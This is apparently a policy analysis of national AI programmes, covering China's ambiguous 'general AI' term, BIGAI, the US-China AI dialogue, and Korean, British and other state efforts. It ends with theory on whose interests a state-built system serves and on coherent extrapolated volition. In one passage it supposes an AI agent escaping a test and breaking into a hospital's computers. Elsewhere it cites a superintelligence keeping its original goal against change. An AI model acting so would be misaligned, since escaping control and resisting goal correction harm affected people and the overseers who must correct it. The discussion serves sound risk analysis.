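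The Chinese term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a model that handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT does. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". The ambiguity comes from *tongyong*, which means "general", often in the sense of "usable for many purposes". Official texts rarely define the term.

In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote *tongyong* AI, a term that has been translated in two ways. The Beijing Municipal Government's English version (2023) translates it as "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". CSET's translation of a later city plan that cites the measures, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". The first wording suggests that the city had an AGI programme in 2023, whereas the second suggests that it was helping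 companies to build chatbots.

Context sometimes shows whether *tongyong* AI means "general-purpose AI" or AGI. The city's English text refers to sustainable growth in the AGI "sector", but "general-purpose AI" fits better there, because a sector can hardly grow if nobody can yet make its product. In a text about finding a route to *tongyong* AI, the term is more likely to mean AGI.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

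The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The Chinese text uses the term for general AI once, in a list of theories to study. DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) translates the term as "common AI", which shows that the passage hardly suggested human-level machines to the translators.

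A bolder-sounding passage calls for systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but it is about "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which the plan elsewhere describes as having a human in the loop. A doctor working with a good image-reading model may diagnose better than any doctor alone, and the pair would then exceed human level in this sense, even though the model can only read scans. The plan also calls for brain-inspired systems capable of "intelligence growth". This is the closest the plan comes to self-improvement, but the phrase appears without explanation in a paragraph about chips.

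Official interest grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT. In February 2023 Beijing's economic bureau promised to help leading companies create a model "benchmarked against ChatGPT", according to TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023). In April the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to take the development of general AI seriously and guard against its risks.

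Beijing's measures followed in May. China Justice Observer's *Beijing promotes artificial intelligence development* lists a public computing centre, open training data, research on large models, and trials in government services and medicine. Companies would get state-funded computing power, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Beijing to provide computing resources to AI firms*. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* interprets the measures as an attempt to ease shortages of computing power and data. In November the southern province of Guangdong issued 22 measures for the "General Artificial Intelligence Industry", as InvestHK's *Guangdong issued "22 Implementation Opinions"* translates the term. Most of these measures are industrial policy, in which the state pays for shared resources and companies decide what to build.

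The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. It aims to have new smart devices and AI agents reach more than 70% of their potential users in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It supports research on several technical routes but does not appear to mention general AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, implies the same by calling the 2026 plan the first major national policy document to use the term since the Politburo's statement.

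### One clause in the five-year plan

China's legislature approved the new five-year plan in March 2026. Such plans set priorities for every ministry and province, so even a short phrase can affect budgets. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the single mention in 2017 meant something other than AGI.

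The Chinese text of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) encourages work on AI agents, robots, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. It then says 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general AI". The English version in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* has "actively exploring", but "actively" is not in the Chinese.

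The next sentence uses *tongyong* again, this time for general-purpose models, to be developed alongside specialised ones for industry. Both sentences could therefore be about general-purpose AI, but the AGI reading of the first seems more natural, because China already had general-purpose models in 2026 and didn't need to look for a path to them. Either way, "explore" is cautious wording that doesn't commit the state to a date or a particular method.

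The plan uses a stronger verb in its list of frontier research, where the entry on brain science ends with a call to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". That is harder to read as a reference to office software. But the phrase follows several lines on brain disease and measuring neural activity, and the plan does not define the system or give it a budget. The list's separate entry on AI covers chips, software, model design and safety, but does not mention general intelligence.

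The answer to the first of the four questions, whether an official document names AGI as something to build, is therefore a qualified yes for China. The answer to the second is no, because neither the 2017 plan nor the five-year plan calls for an AI that designs its own successor.

### Zhu Songchun's institute

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is much more explicit. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist, founded it in 2020 after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles. The city of Beijing and national ministries support the institute, which works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities and hosts a state key laboratory for general AI. It does not seem to publish a full budget, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the state pays.

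Zhu also belongs to China's main political advisory body. In 2023 he urged the country to give general AI the importance it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and its first satellite. His proposal was a Chinese counterpart to the American commission's call for a Manhattan Project, which came a year and a half later. Zhu could only recommend it, and three years later the national plan called only for China to "explore" general AI.

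Zhu doubts that larger language models will lead to general intelligence, and he compares a parrot with a crow to explain why. A parrot learns to repeat phrases from a great many examples. Crows in some cities have learned to drop nuts on the road, let cars crack them, and collect the pieces when the traffic stops. They worked out this plan without thousands of examples, because they wanted food and understood a little about cause and effect. Zhu calls this "small data, big task".

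BIGAI is trying to build agents that choose their own tasks. Its researchers give an agent values, such as a preference for a tidy room. The agent compares the room with those values, picks a task that would improve it, plans using a model of cause and effect, and then acts. Beijing's 2023 measures offered support for agents driven by values and causality, which is almost exactly Zhu's approach, so the city was backing a research route to AGI as well as an industry.

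The institute's best-known system is Tong Tong, a virtual little girl presented in January 2024. In demonstrations, Tong Tong straightened a crooked picture, fetched a stool if the picture was too high, and wiped up spilled milk without instructions. BIGAI compared the first version to a child of three or four and a later one to a child of five or six.

These comparisons are generous. A four-year-old can find a cloth in a kitchen she has never seen. Tong Tong operates in a simulated home, and the institute's engineers decided which objects it contains and how they behave. The demonstrations show that an agent can choose sensible tasks for itself in such a home, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope elsewhere.

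Zhu's team has also proposed its own test, the Tong test. The researchers reasonably argue that a fixed list of questions cannot measure general intelligence, because developers can train for those questions. Their test puts an agent in a simulated world that can generate any number of tasks, and assesses its abilities and values. The same institute designed Tong Tong, the simulated world and the test, and no outside laboratory appears to have published an evaluation of Tong Tong's general abilities, so there is no good evidence that it is close to AGI. Tong Tong sets its own tasks but does not redesign how it learns.

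### How the state steers private laboratories

Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai build most of China's strongest models. The state does not run these companies, but it has several ways to influence them.

The state funds AI partly through investment. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI industry fund with about 60 billion yuan, roughly $8 billion. City governments also buy shares, and in March 2025 state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, now called Z.ai. For research grants, the five-year plan favours contests. Officials may publish a problem and let any capable team volunteer to solve it, or fund several teams at once and drop the slower ones. The plan also promises the company in charge of a project more freedom to choose its technical approach, partners and spending, so the state would often pay for research without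 directing it.

Chips give officials more control. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The authorities have pressed AI companies to use Chinese hardware. But by April 2026 they had not put similar pressure on companies over their training methods, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), although several laboratories faced accusations of large-scale "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

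The pressure to buy Chinese chips can slow AI training. If a domestic chip does half the work of a foreign one, a three-month training run takes six months or needs twice as many chips. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible might let its laboratories use the fastest chips they could get. The Chinese government may reasonably think that a delay is less risky than depending on a supplier the US government can cut off, but it is still putting self-reliance ahead of speed.

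The government is also a customer. The plan says it should buy and lease computing services, purchase more domestic technology, and introduce large models into public offices in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". Ministries want AI to process applications or answer questions from the public. Companies win such contracts with reliable products, which gives them little reason to spend more on AGI research.

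Companies in China need official clearance before releasing many AI products. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules also restrict the content that models may generate. However, they do not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, so a laboratory could train a much more capable system and use it to automate AI research without registering it. Officials would then have to rely on other ways of finding out, notably the state's shareholdings.

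### Is Beijing seeking AGI?

William Hannas, a former CIA specialist on China, and his colleagues at CSET think it is. They have argued since 2022 roughly as follows.

1. Chinese officials and leading scientists have said for years that they want general AI.
2. State institutes pursue it by several routes, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world.
3. Some of these routes may need much less computing power than ever-larger language models.
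4. So American chip restrictions might not stop China, and analysts who watch only language models could miss a breakthrough.

The first two claims have good support. BIGAI's purpose fits them, as does the five-year plan's phrase about a brain-inspired system. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) also collects doubts among Chinese scientists that language models alone would be enough for general AI. The third claim is only a possibility, since no brain-inspired system has come close to the best language models in general ability. Counting research papers also gives limited evidence of the state's priorities, because China funds an enormous amount of science and researchers everywhere describe their work with words that attract grants.

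Other analysts think the government is mainly interested in using AI in factories and offices. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, identifies the aims as self-reliance and spreading AI through the economy, and adds that there is a lot of hype. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that the government puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier research. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". The plan has a whole chapter on the use of AI but mentions general AI in only one clause.

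The targets support this reading. The head of China's planning agency predicted in March 2026 that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, a goal the 2017 plan had already set. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a city AI plan published in July, gives local officials two targets to meet, a core industry worth more than 250 billion yuan and over 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents. The adoption target matches the national one.

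But the space a plan gives to a goal is a poor measure of how much leaders want it. Five-year plans guide thousands of officials. Nearly all of them can help factories install AI and very few can help invent AGI, so a government that cared deeply about AGI might still write mostly about factories. The two aims are also compatible, because companies that sell AI to factories can put the money and data they gain into research.

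Spending is a better test of China's state plans. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of China's annual GDP, which has passed 140 trillion yuan, would be about 560 billion yuan a year.

| Item | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| A project costing 0.4% of China's GDP | 560 a year |
| Central government's science and technology budget, all fields, 2025 | about 398 a year |
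| Alibaba's plan for AI and cloud computing, announced in 2025 | 380 over three years |
| National AI industry fund | 60 in total |

A Chinese AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost more than the central government's entire published science budget. Provinces, state-owned companies and the armed forces have their own money, so they might still be able to fund one together. But a project that size would also need a vast number of advanced chips, which China lacks. A small secret laboratory would still be possible, as in the United States.

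In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal and predicted a stage at which AI would improve itself. These statements come much closer to describing a superintelligence programme than anything in the state's plans, but Alibaba is a private company.

The public evidence supports the analysts who say that most of the state's effort now goes to industrial use. Hannas and his colleagues are right that general AI is a real long-term aim and that the state pays people to work on it. The priorities could change quickly. The five-year plan asks officials to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters for AI. If the state built one and reserved it for a single developer working on general AI, that would be much stronger evidence of a race than the wording of any plan.

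### Talks with the United States

China and the United States began formal talks on AI risks while competing for chips and customers. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and set up what the White House calls the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

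The U.S. name for the talks overstates their subject, because Washington now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The two governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could be the more useful half of the deal. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it, but Washington would depend on the company to report what had happened.

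Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow down. Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

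Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a different account. As quoted by Rediff, it said that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it is not limited to the military, but weaker because it reports what Xi proposed rather than what both men agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less reliable source, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" and adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

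The two sides remained far apart during the rest of the meeting. Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had recently tightened its limits on chip exports to China, and Bessent said restrictions on advanced chips would continue.

Bessent's version of the promise would be hard to enforce even if both sides meant it. A system could pick forty targets and give an officer thirty seconds to approve the list. The officer would be involved in the decision but would have no time to check a single target. An inspector who saw only the officer's signature could not tell this approval from one given after an hour of careful review. The promise also concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could keep it and still build the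 most powerful system they can.

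## State AI programmes in other countries

Outside the United States and China, governments mostly fund sovereign AI, and most let companies choose their own research. Britain's fund is typical. South Korea has gone further by proposing a budget for a frontier model, and its officials talk openly about AGI and, more recently, superintelligence.

### Britain's Sovereign AI Fund

In April 2026 the British government launched a £500 million fund for AI companies. Kendall (2026) argued in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* that Britain had to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".

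The fund works like a venture capital firm. It buys shares in young companies and negotiates rights of first refusal, which let it invest before others when a company next raises money. By the launch it had made two investments and signed five of these agreements. The official limit is £20 million per investment, according to 150sec (2026), and a start-up can also get up to a million hours of free processing on GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. Researchers the companies hire from abroad can get a visa decision within one working day. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026) also lists grants of $1.3 million to $12 million for datasets and automated laboratories.

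A million GPU hours is little compute by frontier standards. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% efficiency a million hours gives roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Berg and Ho's figures imply that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A start-up that spent its whole allowance on one model would reach about 7% of GPT-4's training compute.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs the fund, and James Wise, a partner at the investment firm Balderton Capital, chairs it. An investment committee picks the companies, "free from political interference" in Kendall's words, and the companies decide what to build. If the fund puts £10 million into a company worth £90 million before the investment, it owns a tenth of the company, and the other shareholders can outvote it.

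Kendall did not mention AGI or superintelligence. She came closest when she praised companies whose agents "learn and improve continuously from real world use". One of the fund's early investments, Ineffable Intelligence, is building systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. Its founder, David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, has reportedly described his aim as superintelligence.

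A system can learn from experience without redesigning itself. Silver's earlier program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but people had written its learning algorithm. This distinction is getting harder to maintain. In a 2025 paper in Nature, Silver and his colleagues had a computer search for a learning rule, and the rule it found beat the hand-written ones on Atari games. So the British state owns part of a company, Ineffable, that may well attempt recursive self-improvement. The state doesn't direct the company, and even the fund's maximum investment would give it very little influence, because Ineffable reportedly sought about $1 billion from its first investors.

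The fund is also small compared with private investment. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion in venture capital in the year before the launch, according to a department statement in Computer Weekly (2026). A later budget added £140 million, mainly for government purchases of AI and for robotics.

### South Korea's elimination contest

In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products can build on. The original target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry lends each team GPUs and eliminates the weaker teams in stages.

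| Date | Teams left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 5 | Ministry chooses Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research |
| January 2026 | 3 | Naver Cloud and NC AI go out |
| Early 2026 | 4 | Motif Technologies, a start-up, enters through a revival round |
| August 2026 | 3 | Motif goes out |
| February 2027 | 2 | Ministry plans to name the finalists |

The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had developed themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists technical ability and experience among the first criteria. Independence was harder to judge. A team can train every weight in a model from random starting values, or further train weights that a foreign company has published. The second method is much cheaper but still depends on the foreign developer's work. Some cases fall in between, such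 as a Korean language model with a borrowed component for reading images. Naver, widely seen as one of the strongest entrants, was eliminated amid allegations that it had used foreign technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). It did not reapply.

In August the ministry gave benchmarks 40 points, expert judgement 35 and user judgement 25. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that Motif scored highest of the four teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international ranking, but apparently did badly with users. The gap between first and fourth place was 5 points in the user test, 4 on benchmarks and 2.4 among the experts, so the user test affected the result most, despite carrying the fewest points.

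That is an odd way to look for the most capable model, though it may be a sensible way to choose one for government offices. Motif scored 47 on the index, while the best American models scored between 61 and 63. Its score was about 75% of the top score, and reaching 95% would have required nearly 60. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung credited the contest with helping a Korean model to third place in the world. He presumably meant third by country, since at least three American models were far ahead.

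### A Korean frontier model

The ministry responded with a second, much larger programme. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities at expert level, and the US government restricted its export. President Lee Jae-myung compared relying on such a model to having your front door guarded by someone else, who might take offence, throw it open and walk away. The remark appears in OhmyNews' *배경훈 "GPU 1만 장 지원하면 우리도 '미토스급' AI 만든다"*, a report on a July briefing at which science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the president that South Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000 GPUs. Each contest team then had 753.

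The ministry's proposed budget for 2027 includes 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion, for this frontier model. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won is for training data. The GPU budget is 390 million won per chip, almost three times what the government budgeted per chip for 15,000 GPUs in 2026, so it probably also covers servers, networks and perhaps a building. Companies have to match the state's investment with private money.

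According to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*, the country would hold a competitive tender after parliament votes on the budget in December, choose a winner as early as February and start work in March. The model would have between 2 trillion and about 10 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), compared with 300 billion to 1 trillion for models in the contest.

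The state would buy shares in the project instead of giving a grant, but in October Bae still could not tell parliament how large the public stake would be or whether there would be a new company. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, described a company with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion of private, and objected that it could give a few firms a monopoly. On those figures the state would own about 31%. Unless it had special voting rights, the private investors, rather than the government, could decide what the company built and who used it.

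Critics also ask why South Korea needs two programmes with such similar targets. Bae replies in The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that the contest serves industry and public offices, while the frontier model is for countering cyber threats and solving problems that people have not yet been able to solve. This distinction has some merit, because a factory inspecting welds needs a cheap, fast model more than a highly capable one. But if the frontier model succeeds, its developer could make smaller versions for factories, which would compete with the contest winners' models.

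### AGI and superintelligence in Korean plans

South Korea also has a programme with AGI in its name. In January 2025 the science ministry planned a 1 trillion won project to develop AGI technology, according to the news site My Daily. Much less money is visible in the 2026 budget. The Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI* lists 60 billion won for a group of research projects that includes "readiness" for AGI, led by the private sector. Even if all of it went to AGI, it would be about one eightieth of the frontier programme's budget. In August 2026 the ministry said it would review how its AGI projects fit with the planned frontier model.

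Bae went further in October. *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다* (이, 2026) reports that he told parliament South Korea also needed frontier AI to prepare a response to the superintelligence that the United States and China were discussing. He spoke only of responding to superintelligence, and it isn't clear which meaning he had in mind, since Washington had just renamed all AI "Super Intelligence".

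On the four-question test, the answer for South Korea is a qualified yes on whether it names AGI as something to develop and a yes on whether it proposes public money. Its published plans do not call for AI that designs its own successor, the state may not control the frontier project, and nobody has built the system.

### Japan, Europe, the Gulf and Russia

The sums in this table cover different periods and often include private money, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

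| | Official aim | Money | Compute | System built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | The "most AI-friendly country" in the world | About ¥1 trillion over five years for domestic models, planned | 6,128 H200 chips in the public ABCI 3.0 computer | LLM-jp, a family of open Japanese models |
| European Union | An "AI continent" | €20 billion for data centres, public and private | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each, planned | EuroLLM, a 22-billion-parameter open model |
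| United Arab Emirates | World leader in AI by 2031 | No single published total | A one-gigawatt first phase near Abu Dhabi, under construction | Falcon |
| Saudi Arabia | Among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030 | $20 billion investment target, including private money | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, planned | ALLaM, an Arabic model |
| Russia | Research towards "universal (strong)" AI, among other aims | Roughly 30 billion roubles for a federal AI project, 2021–24 | One exaflop by 2030, planned | GigaChat, from state-controlled Sberbank |

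**Japan** has the official goal that sounds most like self-improvement. Its Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious long-term research, calls for robots by 2050 that learn on their own, adapt to their surroundings and "evolve themselves in intelligence". It also aims for AI that makes scientific discoveries without human direction. The theme is the "co-evolution" of AI and robots, in which better software makes a robot more capable and the robot's experience improves the software. The goal could include self-redesign, but a robot that only kept learning would also meet it. The goal does not mention AGI. The larger sum in the table comes from a separate plan, reported in December 2025, to support a new company that would build a trillion-parameter model for Japanese industry.

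**The European Union** is planning "gigafactories", which are large shared computing sites, each owned by a consortium of companies and public bodies. In February 2025 the European Commission described them as "akin to a CERN for AI", but CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has its own staff and a common research programme. The Commission's Frontier AI Initiative, announced in October 2025, is closer to a joint laboratory, since it is supposed to bring Europe's leading companies and researchers together to work on advanced models. In its AI plan of April 2025, the Commission said it expected the next generation of models to move towards AGI, but the plan does not set up a public project to build it.

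In September 2023, the **United Arab Emirates'** state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, one of the largest open models of its time, which it had trained on up to 4,096 GPUs. Since then, much of the country's AI money has gone into data centres and shares in American developers, including OpenAI and xAI. A later Emirati reasoning model, K2 Think, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, so it would probably have failed South Korea's independence test.

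**Saudi Arabia** works mainly through HUMAIN, a company that its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. HUMAIN develops ALLaM and builds data centres. In early 2026 it announced a $3 billion investment in xAI, nearly as much as South Korea plans to spend on its own frontier model. The investment made HUMAIN a minority shareholder in a leading developer, which does not normally give it the power to decide what the developer's models do.

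**Russia** has the clearest official statement on AGI of the five. The national strategy that President Putin approved by decree in October 2019 says the aims of basic research should include creating "universal (strong)" AI, which it describes as AI that can, like a person, solve different kinds of problems, think and adapt. The research priorities include autonomous self-learning and algorithms that imitate biological decision-making, "such as a swarm of bees or an anthill". The strategy also warns that strong AI could do harm. Russia gets a clearer yes on the first question than China does, because the decree defines strong AI and presents it as something to create.

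Russia's resources do not match that ambition. A 2024 revision of the strategy set a target of one exaflop of supercomputing power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, which about 1,000 H100 chips can do in the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. If Russia is measuring in the more precise arithmetic of scientific computing, it would need about 15,000. Sanctions make it difficult for Russia to buy the best chips. The strategy doesn't include a goal of building machines that redesign themselves.

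### Why governments want their own models

Security of supply is the most common motive, and the Mythos restrictions are a real example of the risk. But a country that makes its own model can still depend on imported chips. More than four fifths of South Korea's frontier budget would pay for Nvidia hardware, which Washington can also restrict. The contest gave this problem a little weight, and Upstage earned praise for using chips from the Korean company FuriosaAI. Once a country has the chips and a trained model, however, a foreign supplier can stop future deliveries but can't switch off the existing model. This makes the country more independent until the model is out of date.

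Language affects the training data. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and a list of tokens built mainly from English splits other languages into more pieces. If a Korean document takes twice as many tokens as its English translation, a company that charges by the token will charge twice as much for it, and the model can process only half as much Korean text at once. Adding Korean text when building the list removes much of this difference. More Korean books, laws and conversations in the training data also teach a model things that a translation from English would miss. SK Telecom's model did well on Korean in the August evaluation, and the EuroLLM developers trained theirs on all 24 official EU languages.

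Governments also have cultural reasons to choose the data their models are trained on. In November 2023 Putin complained that Western models could ignore Russian culture and called Western dominance of the technology unacceptable. A model learns from its training data which events are famous and which opinions are normal. Domestic data can correct a foreign bias, but a government that selects the data can just as easily introduce its own.

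The participating companies care most about industry. LG AI Research is aiming at power generation, chemicals and biotechnology, while SK Telecom has supplied a model for defence. Reliability and low running costs are valuable in these uses. The Korean government also wants a public benefit that voters will notice. *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다* (정, 2026) describes a free chatbot built on domestic models, planned for the end of 2026, which would tell users about state benefits and apply for them on their behalf.

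### Could any of them build a frontier model?

The four big American technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. South Korea's $3.5 billion would cover less than two days of that spending, and Japan's entire five-year plan would cover a little over three. The EU's €20 billion, the largest sum in the table that targets computing for AI models, would cover less than twelve days. These comparisons make the state programmes look weaker than they are, because training a single model takes only a small part of the companies' spending.

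Training compute is a fairer measure. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic ordinarily used for training. With Berg and Ho's allowances for efficiency and precision, 10,000 of them running for 100 days would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 14 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly 70% of the compute used for the largest model known in mid-2025. The Korean programme could therefore train models in 2027 at about the scale American companies had reached two years earlier.

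A model of that size could still be very good, because training methods improve and Chinese developers have done well with fewer chips. Nam reports that the Korean government is aiming to compete with the leading Chinese open models. That looks possible, but matching the best American models looks much less likely. Bae had become more cautious by October, when he told parliament that resources alone would not produce a model like Mythos. *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보* (이, 2026) also reports that he admitted South Korea had no access to Mythos, so its researchers could not test the model they hoped to match.

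The EU could do more if it gave one gigafactory to one team. With 100,000 Rubin-class chips, that team could run a training job ten times as large as South Korea's, but the Commission wants researchers and companies across Europe to share the sites. The Emirati campus will have room for several hundred thousand chips in its first phase, but OpenAI and other American companies will run much of it, and the chips need US export licences.

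## Whose interests a government-built system would serve

The builders of a national AI system could design it to benefit all of humanity, the citizens who pay for it, the government of the day or a handful of officials. If a chatbot serves the wrong people, a later government can train a new one, but it might not be able to replace a superintelligent system. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that such a system would have a reason to keep its original goal, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Bostrom finds this encouraging, because a friendly system would stay friendly. By the same reasoning, a system built to keep one party in power would keep that goal too. Bostrom also warns that developers might build a system to serve only themselves or "those who commissioned it".

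### Four points of entry

A state's interests can enter an AI system through its model specification, its training data, the tests it must pass and the authority to instruct it. Suppose Norland, the invented country with the ten-year AI plan, is arguing with its neighbour Sudland over a fishing ground and wants its national model to favour its claim.

The model specification is the written statement of how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow, and developers use it in training. Norland's ministry could add an instruction to support the national claim. If the ministry publishes the specification, anyone can find that instruction. William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, told 80,000 Hours that the character that developers give their models already matters because the models deal with millions of people every day.

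The ministry could get a similar result by giving the developer training data that includes Norland's newspapers and court rulings but leaves out Sudland's. This is much harder to detect, since no one can read all of a modern training set.

Approval tests can shape a model to fit officials' opinions even if its specification is neutral. Suppose a ministry approves a model only if its officials accept at least 950 of its answers to 1,000 questions on history and law. If the developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the highest score, it selects the version that agrees most with the officials. The developer also has little reason to stop the model from helping the police spy on the opposition if no test checks for this.

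The authority to instruct a system includes the power to change it or switch it off. A model with a fair specification and balanced data would still serve the ministry if the ministry's orders overrode everyone else's. Officials could tell it to plan the seizure of Sudland's boats. For a very capable system, this authority is probably the most important of the four, because orders can cover situations that the designers never considered. The specification can limit the authority by listing orders that the model must refuse, but whoever can rewrite the specification can remove the limit.

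Researchers have measured some effects of state rules on existing models. They have only theory for a superintelligent system, and much of it starts from the question of whose wishes the system should follow.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want after much more thought. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B, which Fred would have asked for had he known, his volition. The full procedure applies this idea to everyone alive.

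1. The system builds a model of people's minds, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It estimates what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".
3. It measures how reliable each estimate is. A wish may be unpredictable or contradict itself, or it may be so far from the person's present views that he or she could not understand it.
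4. It looks for strong, clear wishes that many people share and few oppose. This is different from a majority vote, since a firm preference held by 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.
5. It acts on those wishes, and needs much less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world towards one particular future. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it stops or calls a programmer instead of guessing.

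The second step can overrule what people say they want. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The system finds that Fred actually hates Steve, but that he also believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a man who hates nobody. It concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a starting point. Extrapolated humanity could use it to choose a different system, a constitution or no AI at all. While writing the essay, he came to doubt that the rules for weighing agreement belonged in the procedure, because they might make the procedure too hard to replace. He left both opinions in the essay and said it was already obsolete.

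He had several reasons for refusing to install one group's values. People have hundreds of drives, so a system that followed ten fine principles would ignore everything the list left out. For example, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. The list could also be wrong. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some practice common today may look just as bad later, but a system with fixed principles could not learn this. He also argued that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

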